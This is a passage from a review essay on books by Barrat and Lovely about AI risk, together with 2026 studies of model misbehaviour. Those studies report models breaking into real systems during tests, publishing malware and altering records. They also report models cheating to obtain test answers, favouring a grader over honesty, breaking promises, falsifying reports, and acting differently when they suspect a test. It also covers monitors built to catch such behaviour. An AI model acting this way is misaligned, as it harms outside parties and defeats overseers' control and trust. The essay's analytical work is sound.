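Barrat starts with generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, pictures or computer code. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his book, he complains that these systems hallucinate, or state false things in a believable way. He imagines a chatbot citing a 2019 study on chocolate and memory by Dr. Leah Wolfe of Stanford, with volume and issue number, when neither the study nor Dr. Wolfe exists.

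Like Yampolskiy, he complains that even the designers of these systems can't explain how the systems reach their answers. As the models grow, they pick up skills nobody programmed into them, such as translation.

Barrat also covers copyright. One of his chapters is titled "Generative AI on Trial", and Blinkist's summary of *The Intelligence Explosion* lists copyright battles among the problems he discusses. Writers, artists and newspapers say that AI companies copied their work without permission to train models. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Rulings in favor of these copyright owners would not settle whether people can control AI. But the lawsuits are some evidence of how the companies behave, because the companies used the material before arguing about whether that was legal.

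### Do errors make a takeover more likely?

It isn't obvious why a made-up chocolate study should make anyone fear an AI takeover. A blogger at Quicksilber raised this problem in a 2014 review of *Our Final Invention*, Barrat's earlier book, after a bad internet connection delayed the writing. The blogger suggested that the growing number of computer glitches might mean advanced AI was more likely to get out of control, or that it would be harder to build than either optimists or pessimists expected.

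What a failure shows depends on whether it comes from incompetence or dishonesty, because training corrects incompetence but only makes dishonesty harder to detect. Hallucination looks mostly like incompetence, so more capable systems will probably do less of it. If anything, it is evidence against an early takeover, since a machine that can't cite a journal correctly is unlikely to outwit the world's governments. Some hallucination may be closer to dishonesty, if a company's training methods rewarded confident guesses over admissions of ignorance.

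Opacity is better evidence for Barrat's argument. Engineers who can't explain how a weak system reaches its answers will probably find a stronger one at least as hard to explain. The systems' unexpected skills also support his argument, since they show that companies don't fully know in advance what they are building.

Barrat weakens his argument when he writes that "common sense is not something AI has ever demonstrated" to explain how a superintelligence asked to eliminate cancer might do it by eliminating people. A machine able to kill eight billion people would surely know that the person didn't want this. If it knew and didn't care, the danger would come from its goals, and the silly mistakes AI makes today would be little evidence of that danger.

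AI can also do a lot of harm without being superintelligent. Barrat mentions the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs bought and sold shares faster than people could follow. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 99% of them right still makes ten mistakes a day, and people may stop checking its work because it is rarely wrong. This is a good reason to keep such an AI out of power stations. Barrat's argument about an AI takeover requires far more capable machines, and he relies on I. J. Good to explain where they would come from.

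### The last invention

Good was a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In a 1965 passage that the website Fourmilab quotes, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

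Good was hopeful in 1965, and he opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. Barrat discovered that Good later changed his mind, and reported it in the chapter of *Our Final Invention* that io9 reprinted as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In a 1998 note, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. The discovery doesn't show that Good's second opinion was better than his first.

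The argument takes only a few sentences, but it needs several assumptions.

I. J. Good simply assumes that someone has built a machine that far surpasses every human. Barrat starts with a machine only as smart as a human, which might soon be able to make itself smarter. But most humans couldn't improve an AI system even if they had years to try, so Barrat's argument requires a machine as good as a professional AI researcher, and probably a great many copies of it.

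Intelligence also has to be what limits AI research. Researchers test their ideas in experiments that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Smarter researchers would run fewer useless experiments, but they would still have to wait for the useful ones to finish. If chips or electricity are scarce, designers who are twice as intelligent won't make progress twice as fast.

Each improvement also has to lead to another of similar size. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs a successor with an ability of 150. If every later machine is also 50% more capable than its designer, the next three score about 225, 338 and 506. But if the work gets harder and each gain is only half the previous one, they score about 175, 188 and 194, and no machine ever reaches 200. Good's reasoning supports only the claim that every machine designs a better one, which is true in both cases.

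Someone also has to let the process run, and a company could stop after each generation to test what it had made. The machine might also hold off on designing a much cleverer successor, because if alignment is as hard as Yampolskiy believes, it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals.

None of these assumptions is absurd, and AI already writes much of the code at the companies that develop it. But Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, says in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, and that futurists have been peddling self-improvement since the 1960s to avoid discussing technical details. The idea's age doesn't make it wrong, but he is right that the details are missing, since people could accept everything Good wrote and still disagree about whether the explosion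 would take a weekend or a century.

### Twenty doublings

Barrat is much more definite about speed. In WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming*, a May 2026 interview, he said that once AI is as smart as people, its intelligence will probably double every few days or months "from now until the end of time". He said it would soon be a million times more intelligent than we are.

Reaching a million from one takes about twenty doublings. That would take less than three weeks at one doubling a day, less than two years at one a month, and forty years at one every two years. People could do a lot to protect themselves in forty years, so the doubling time matters greatly, and Barrat offered no evidence for his. He compared the growth to water lilies that double every few days, but lilies stop spreading once they cover the pond.

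The phrase "a million times more intelligent" is hard to interpret. Barrat defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems in a variety of new situations, an idea he takes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. A machine that solves 60% of a set of problems can't become twice as good at solving them. It could work faster or move on to harder problems, but nobody has a scale for measuring that as a millionfold increase in intelligence. Barrat's argument doesn't depend on the number, though. He says his German shepherd knows about car rides, dinner and perhaps ten other important things. If machines could out-plan people as thoroughly as Barrat out-plans his dog, people would not be in charge.

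Barrat also describes a "slow route" to the explosion in a book extract published by Big Think. He quotes Peter Park, an AI safety researcher, who says that big technology companies want to reduce people's economic leverage to zero. People would lose their jobs, then their money, and then their influence over politicians. This could happen over many years, without any machine doubling its intelligence overnight.

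Barrat's evidence for the slow route is mixed. He reports that 260,000 technology jobs disappeared in 2023, but many of the companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and the AI of 2023 could replace few of those workers. He cites a Brookings Institution forecast that by 2030 AI could displace 1.3 to 2.3 million American jobs and create 1.4 to 2.4 million, a small net gain. He also cites a McKinsey forecast of 400 to 800 million workers displaced worldwide and at most 230 million new jobs. He fairly says that the estimates vary widely. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, said that over many decades AI tools left to the market would replace labour. Barrat suggests, without evidence, that Suleyman added "over many decades" only to avoid an angry reaction.

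The step from lost jobs to lost political influence also needs an argument. Retired people have given up their jobs, but politicians still court them because they vote. Park's worry makes more sense if the machines' owners could also do without the soldiers, police officers and civil servants who put election results into effect.

### Why would it turn on us?

To argue that a superintelligence would be dangerous, Barrat relies heavily on Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper on "basic AI drives" he thinks should be famous. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Barrat told WXXI that this is certain because Omohundro "proved mathematically" that it is so. But the mathematics describes an ideal agent that always pursues its goals consistently, and researchers still have to find out how closely a particular AI system resembles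 that ideal.

Barrat also described what he called a toy example, an experiment in which an AI arranged for its maker to be gassed because the man planned to unplug it. This appears to be a simulation that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which models cancelled an emergency alert and left a fictional executive trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. The researchers had set up the situation to leave the models few other options.

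When a listener asked how AI would kill everyone, Barrat's main answer was that it could shut down the power grid. Without refrigeration, food would run out, and he cited a congressional estimate that only one American in ten would be alive a year later. Another listener asked why an AI that didn't want to be turned off would cut the power. Barrat thought it would first find another source of energy, or black out a region it didn't depend on. He couldn't say what the other source would be, but was sure that something a thousand times more intelligent than people would find one. This argument is hard to dispute because the assumption of unlimited ability can fill any gap in the story.

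### Does Barrat listen to people who disagree?

Barrat has interviewed many of the best-known people in AI. He told WXXI that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the researchers Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all say that nobody fully understands how large language models work. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind these models. Barrat credits Yudkowsky with many of the ideas about existential risk. He also often repeats a remark the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made to him, that people steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures, so something more intelligent would steer it instead.

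As a reporter researching *Our Final Invention*, Barrat noticed a pattern that a theorist might have missed, which he calls the "five minute problem". AI experts would lecture for most of an hour, then mention in the last five minutes that the technology might destroy us.

In his 2014 review of *Our Final Invention*, Peter McCluskey called Barrat "insufficiently curious" about why many AI experts disagreed with him, and said that Barrat treated critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In McCluskey's experience, critics who ignored one step of the argument had often considered another step and rejected it. Scientific American's reviewer, who knew Barrat personally, was kinder and wrote that he stated the case "for (and against)" AI.

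McCluskey thought Barrat's weakest claim was that AI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI considered this too unlikely to deserve much attention, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. McCluskey wanted him to discuss a machine that took years to surpass people. Barrat's new book answers that objection at least in part by describing a slow route, although in the interview he returned to doublings within days.

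Barrat has done less to address McCluskey's other criticisms. McCluskey asked whether a superintelligence would follow its instructions literally or work out what its makers meant, and complained that people on both sides assumed whichever answer suited them. Barrat still illustrates the danger with a machine that turns the universe into paperclips because someone asked for paperclips. McCluskey also noticed that all Barrat's examples of advanced beings meeting less advanced ones involved Europeans and Native Americans. He suggested adding Japan, which remained independent after its contact with the West, and the ancestors of mitochondria, which have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years.

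Barrat quotes a sceptic, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in support of his own argument. In a public debate in 2023, Mitchell argued against the idea that AI is an existential threat. In the extract, Barrat quotes her view that intelligence involves physical interaction with the world, a common reason for doubting that chatbots are close to human intelligence. He uses it to suggest that AI able to handle images, sound and sensor data will take a big step towards general intelligence. He may be right, but the extract doesn't mention that Mitchell draws a different conclusion.

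McCluskey's complaint still largely applies to Barrat's new book, *The Intelligence Explosion*. Publishers Weekly's review also found few alternative perspectives in it. When the WXXI host asked Barrat why more people don't share his fears, he said they were "not smart enough in this very narrow study" and hadn't read the right books.

### "Let's just unplug it"

In his summary of the book, Barrat asks for strong oversight, regulation and transparency. In a blurb on the library service Hoopla, the publisher hopes that countries can agree to rebuild AI on "comprehensible and safe grounds". By May 2026, Barrat wanted more. He told WXXI that he had stopped trying to be measured because nobody with the power to change course was doing anything, and that if he were king, he would unplug AI until people understood it.

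He also listed smaller steps. He would take free AI away from children and keep AI off the internet and out of sensitive infrastructure. He would make companies pass safety tests, as makers of cars, aircraft and electric toys must. For international enforcement, he wants something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he described as approving nuclear plants before they start up. National regulators actually license the plants, while the agency's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. AI would need both kinds of body, and inspectors would find it harder to know what to look for with software than with plutonium.

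Barrat would spend the time on a "Los Alamos project" for safe AI, named after the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. He says Yudkowsky's institute has worked on the problem for twenty years without progress. More money might help, but the physicists at Los Alamos began with a fairly clear idea of how a bomb would work. Barrat's plan makes sense only if control is possible and people haven't yet learned how to achieve it, so he is closer to McKee than to Yampolskiy. But he is gloomier than McKee and thinks it is practically too late.

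He thought people might change their minds only after what the ethicist Wendell Wallach calls a "chastening accident", one bad enough to frighten them but not to wipe them out.

### Lovely and the machine that makes labour

Two months after that interview, OpenAI reported that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Lovely calls this a "massive, blaring warning shot" in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, his introduction to an essay he wrote for *TIME*. He notes that outsiders didn't yet know how OpenAI had instructed the models. The instructions might reveal whether the models had taken an order to demonstrate their hacking skills too far or had cheated in a new and risky way. But he says people didn't need a warning shot, because they should already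 have been organising to stop AI companies from replacing them.

Lovely, who is on the political left, wrote *Obsolete* for newcomers, especially sceptics and others on the left. In a Complex Systems podcast interview, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, he says that many people on the left distrust Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and so doubt the technology too. He asks them to separate whether AI works from whether it is good for the world. He also cites research in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms.

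According to Lovely, almost nobody wants a machine that makes people obsolete. He says people let companies pursue it because they don't know it is happening, don't think it will work, or don't think anyone can stop it. His publisher, OR Books, says he challenges all three beliefs, and his chapters include "Is AI a Bubble?", "Is AI Impossible?" and "Is AI Inevitable?"

Lovely's economic argument starts with ordinary machines. Owners have long used them to replace some workers, but a farmer who swaps scythes for a tractor still needs a driver. The "Obsoleting Machine" would do the driver's job too. If it works, Lovely expects output to soar and wages to crash, though he admits it won't be quite that simple.

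If a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2, nobody will pay a bookkeeper $20 for it. But if machines are scarce, their owners will use them for the most valuable work, and people may still earn a reasonable wage doing the rest. Wages therefore depend on how many machines companies can build as well as on what the machines can do. Patrick McKenzie, who hosts Complex Systems, also questioned whether AI makes labour itself. He thinks it makes cognition, which would be little help with a burst pipe without a good robot.

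Lovely's evidence on jobs is more specific than Barrat's. A caption in his *Jacobin* article *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026) cites Stanford economists who found in payroll data that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16% in just over a year. This finding is more informative than a count of all jobs lost in the technology industry because it covers the work that AI is best placed to take over, but it is not evidence about whether people can control AI.

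### Does he blame the technology or the race?

Lovely blames both the technology and the race to build it, but he blames the race more. In his *TIME* essay, he accepts safety researchers' view that AI models are unpredictable and become riskier as they become more capable. He still considers deep learning an incredible tool, but one that the wrong people are using for the wrong reasons.

He sets this out as an "Alignment Polycrisis" with four layers. If a government buys an AI to decide who gets disability payments, for example, the technical layer is whether the system follows its instructions, and the normative layer is whether those instructions are good. The economic layer is that a supplier can win the contract by skipping the safety tests and charging less. The geopolitical layer is that ministers may drop the tests for everyone because they fear falling behind China. Better engineering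 would help mainly with the technical layer.

Much of Lovely's evidence is what people in the industry say about their own plans. He spoke to hundreds of researchers, advocates and insiders, including Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky, but also the economist Daron Acemoğlu, who doubts that AI will transform the economy soon, and Deborah Raji, who studies the harm that AI systems already do. Christopher Webb, reviewing the book in Jacobin, says that Lovely treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy and looks at it from above rather than from workers' point of view. Webb adds that a friend of his, a software engineer, dreads hearing "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" whenever his team gets stuck. Claude usually finds an impressive solution, and the friend's colleagues no longer treat him as an authority.

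Lovely also blames governments. He said on Complex Systems that for almost 150 years the United States set up expert agencies to regulate new industries such as railways, radio and drugs. Software escaped this kind of regulation because it arrived in the 1970s, when politicians were turning against it. He cites nuclear power as a complicated technology that officials made very safe, even though few politicians understood the physics. McKenzie said later in the interview that society had more or less abandoned nuclear energy because of a few accidents, and that this had been very bad for humanity. Lovely might not mind if people abandoned AGI the same way, but he wouldn't want them to abandon the AI he hopes to keep.

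### Stopping the "Obsoleting Project"

For most of the time he was writing, Lovely mainly recommended that governments "build a pause button", meaning that they should prepare the tools to halt AI development if they ever needed to. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, he explains why he gave up this recommendation. It had appealed to him mainly because nobody could object to it. Once he had started calling the industry's effort the "Obsoleting Project", it seemed ridiculous to him to prepare to pause it some day instead of stopping it.

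Lovely's title, *Obsolete*, helps make his case, because anyone who accepts that companies are trying to make people obsolete will naturally want them to stop. Many people in those companies would say they are trying to cure diseases or make workers more productive. Lovely replies that their stated goal is a system people couldn't hope to compete with, whatever else they want it for.

Lovely says the ban could end if companies won strong public support and scientists agreed that the machine was safe. He calls the present effort "democratically illegitimate" because its effects would be irreversible and reach everyone. He doesn't explain in the essay how the public would consent, or whether a vote in one country could bind the rest of the world.

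He wants more of some kinds of AI. He often mentions AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, as a tool that even people who say they hate AI tend to like. When asked in Novara Media's *AI Is Not a Bubble. The Reality Is Far Worse* (2026) whether AI could have a positive future, he said yes.

McKenzie pointed out that narrow AI isn't automatically safe, because tools for predicting what proteins do could also help someone design a biological weapon. It may also be hard for a government to stop general systems without losing some of the benefits for science. General-purpose models have produced many of AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, which Lovely lists among the possible warning shots.

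Lovely expects public pressure to bring about the halt. In *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), an essay for *The Guardian*, he quotes Altman's remark that "technology happens because it is possible" and replies that it happens because people make it happen. The final chapter of his book covers the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he credits with getting President Ronald Reagan to reverse his position on arms control. In 1982 about a million people marched in New York, and in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles.

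The Reagan example shows that a government can change its mind about a technology it considers vital. But Reagan also had a partner in the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the two countries never agreed to the general freeze that the marchers had demanded. American protesters can pressure American companies, but to address the geopolitical layer of the polycrisis he describes, Lovely needs Chinese leaders to stop as well.

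### What a reporter can find out

Reporters can establish what companies say and do. For example, Barrat and Lovely both quote the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Barrat reports that Microsoft dismissed its entire team for ethical AI innovation, and Google and Microsoft cut their trust and safety staff in early 2024. An executive who says that safety comes first has to explain such decisions.

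A company's goals are weaker evidence of its capabilities. In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat claimed that Google must have an AGI project, although its research director, Peter Norvig, denied it. McCluskey found that Barrat's only evidence was that Google would have liked AGI. Google bought DeepMind soon after the book came out, so Barrat was right about the company's direction, but he hadn't shown that it already had an AGI project.

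Executives also have reasons to exaggerate. One listener told WXXI that the heads of AI companies are "snake oil salesmen" and that people should stop taking them at their word. An executive who warns that his product could replace most workers is also telling investors that it could be worth a fortune. Hinton's warnings are harder to dismiss this way because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

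Interviews with leading AI researchers can also show what nobody knows. If Hassabis, Russell, Hinton and Bengio all say that they don't fully understand large language models, very likely nobody does. That supports McKee's claim that people don't yet know how to control advanced AI, but not Yampolskiy's claim that they never will.

A reporter in 1850 could not have learned, from any number of interviews with the best mathematicians, which of two unsolved problems was impossible. One was squaring the circle, which means drawing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and ruler. The other was proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Many people had tried both and failed. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that squaring the circle is impossible, and in 1994 Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's theorem after working on it in secret for years.

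This limit matters less to Lovely than to Barrat. Lovely's claim that competition makes companies careless is about how people behave, so a reporter can test it by finding out what a company's engineers said before a release and whether their managers listened.

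## Does the record of recent AI systems support the books?

The books all predict that capable AI systems will act outside their instructions, that training will give them goals nobody intended, and that AI will speed up its own development. McKee and Yampolskiy relied mostly on thought experiments and small cases, such as the program that paused Tetris. In the second half of 2026, AI companies and a British government laboratory published detailed studies of much more capable models, and these studies are a better test of the predictions.

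### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers. All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's system. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to it.

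In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI took it down within an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and altered the company's user records.

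The four incidents covered seven runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, so this behaviour was rare. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and few of those can have also involved a task the model couldn't finish honestly.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this as an honest mistake. The researchers then showed each piece of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only 1% as real during the incident. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it carry on.

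Clear instructions helped, but their effect on Mythos 5 faded quickly. It stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the latest message, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Opus 4.7 was easier to direct, though the operator has to know in advance what to forbid. It went on to contact the real company's system in about 69% of unaltered reruns, and in none after the operator told it that access was forbidden.

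These incidents only partly fit Omohundro's argument, on which Barrat relies, that machines will gather resources and resist being switched off. Mythos 5 briefly looked for money online to help it finish the exercise. But an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit after accidentally making its task impossible, and tried seven more times when a fault in the test software prevented it. In every rerun that started after an internal research model lost its original target, the model quit when Anthropic offered it a way to do so without penalty. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. The models behaved more like Barrat's paperclip maker, which takes a task much too far, than like a machine trying to keep itself running.

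### Knowing better

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had given the models internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out what they could do. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs, about one in five.

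In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation to find out how much evidence would stop the model. On long tasks, a model regularly writes a summary of its work, then continues from it. The researchers inserted up to 16 statements into this summary, saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

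After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that the attack would do harm.

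The result is relevant to McCluskey's reply to McKee that modern AI has enough common sense to understand a rule. Mythos 5 could apply the rule correctly when asked about it and still break it during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

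All this supports McKee's claim that very capable AI is "uncontrollable" in the sense that people don't yet know how to control it. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. McKee proposes that companies predict a model's abilities before training it, but that would have missed the problem here, which was the model's disposition to misbehave.

The incidents are weak evidence for Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible, because they began with avoidable decisions about internet access. Anthropic also believes that current training methods can probably fix these faults, although it calls reliable alignment of extremely powerful models an unsolved problem.

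Lovely's later claim that humanity has already lost control is too broad. The people running these tests failed to direct the models, but no model prevented anyone from stopping it. The testers didn't know at first that they needed to intervene. AISI's incident began on July 25, and its staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. Anthropic's incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, and the company found it in August. Losing track of these systems for a time was serious, but people hadn't permanently lost the power to shut them down.

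Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release gives some support to Lovely's claim about commercial pressure. Anthropic had trained one version partly on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and a second version without them. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

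The company had other reasons, including doubts about the quality of the exercises and weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and it doesn't mention competitors. Still, the decision fits Lovely's prediction that companies will do as much alignment as a good product requires, and that this may not be enough.

### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic and AISI both built simulated tests to compare Mythos 5 with other models. In 150 runs of a cybersecurity test, Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In a separate test on ordinary programming work, it checked whether models would try to leave the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

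| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to leave closed environment (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Anthropic's later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on all three measures. The even newer Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's test. Anthropic also tested several models in a simplified version of the situation in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and none of its released models carried out the attack. So models don't always behave worse as they become more capable.

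How much better the newer models are depends heavily on the test. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in nearly a third of Anthropic's runs, but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of AISI's. The tests counted different behaviours, and Anthropic used another AI to search for ways to bring out bad behaviour. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in an office.

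The models also often recognised that something was artificial. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was fake, which it was. A model may attack more than it would in real life if it judges that nobody can be hurt, and less if it identifies the task as a possible test of its own behaviour. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 flagged this possibility in only 2% of samples, but the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether those models had improved or had just recognised the test.

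By contrast, OpenAI's newer models tried to deliver malicious code more often in AISI's test. GPT-5.5 never tried, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. When GPT-5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. That may explain the increase, since a more capable model meets fewer obstacles. But GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of samples that the results it was getting were made up, so it might act differently in a real setting. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote this in 24% of samples and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such statements may become more common in later models.

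Companies can also restrain a badly aligned model with external controls. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which halt a run while it is in progress, reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. A separate system that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case.

The newer Claude models and the new monitors weaken the case for pessimism about the next few models, though the trend at OpenAI supports it. We can't infer from any of this whether control will hold for a superintelligence, which could be much better than its testers at recognising a test. Yampolskiy's argument about checking a cleverer system applies here in practice, because the better a model becomes at working out when it is being watched, the less testers can infer from its good behaviour in a test about its behaviour elsewhere.

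### Pleasing the grader

Companies train many of their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The companies want the model to learn to do the task well, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards good work.

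To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

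The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader preferred single quotation marks and OpenAI's leaders preferred double. They trained a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy then used more single quotation marks than the second, the model was following the grader's preference rather than the leaders'.

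A capable model might recognise the test and give the answer the testers seemed to want, so the researchers didn't just state the preferences in the prompt. They also needed to present the two authorities as disagreeing, because when they described only one authority's preference, models tended to respond as if everyone else agreed with it.

Højmark and colleagues compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, imaginary European Union laws about programming style. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly against all three. There was little change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents.

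They then ran a test about honesty instead of quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader wanted the task finished and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader wanted the task finished | Broke promise when grader wanted honesty |
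|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A difference in percentages can understate a change near 0% or 100%, so Højmark and colleagues compared odds for the style tests. If a model does something with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p). The late version's odds of breaking a promise were 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, in one case and 0.09/0.91, or about 0.1, in the other, so its belief about the grader multiplied the odds by about 68. For the early version, the factor was about 2.

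The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the invented documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Learning that honesty would score well changed its behaviour. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, in which a model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose training they knew more about. They trained one copy of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom a copy was trained to please, though it did badly with the one trained to please users. They also tested a copy that had learned to cheat on coding tests when trained by Redwood Research, another safety organisation. On one style preference, the original model shifted towards the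 grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating one by 86.

In Anthropic's copy of the Hugging Face attack, the only model to carry out the attack was a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for higher scores. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

This is good evidence that training can teach a model something its makers didn't intend, but weaker evidence for the "goals" in the books. Højmark and colleagues measured how much beliefs about the grader affected behaviour, which doesn't show whether a model values a high score for its own sake or seeks it for some other reason. Wanting a high score is also very different from wanting to turn the universe into paperclips. Their study tested unfinished versions from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some of those tasks.

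A model that keeps its promises only because honesty scores well could be dangerous once nobody is grading it, because it would have no particular reason to keep them. More training might not solve the problem, because a model that behaves well only for the grader still scores well, leaving its makers nothing to correct. For example, when Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more alignment exercises, that version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released version. The extra training may have made the model more careful, or may partly have taught it what Anthropic's graders look for.

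Like the break-ins, this supports McKee's claim about missing knowledge but neither supports nor weakens Yampolskiy's. It also gives some grounds for hope, since researchers found a way to detect a hidden tendency in a model that behaved normally. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs.

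### Is AI speeding up its own development?

OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

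Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code for running finished models.

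A success rate of 46% is useful when a researcher can check each result and try again, but much less useful when an agent runs a project unsupervised. If the project required five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agent would complete all five only about 2% of the time.

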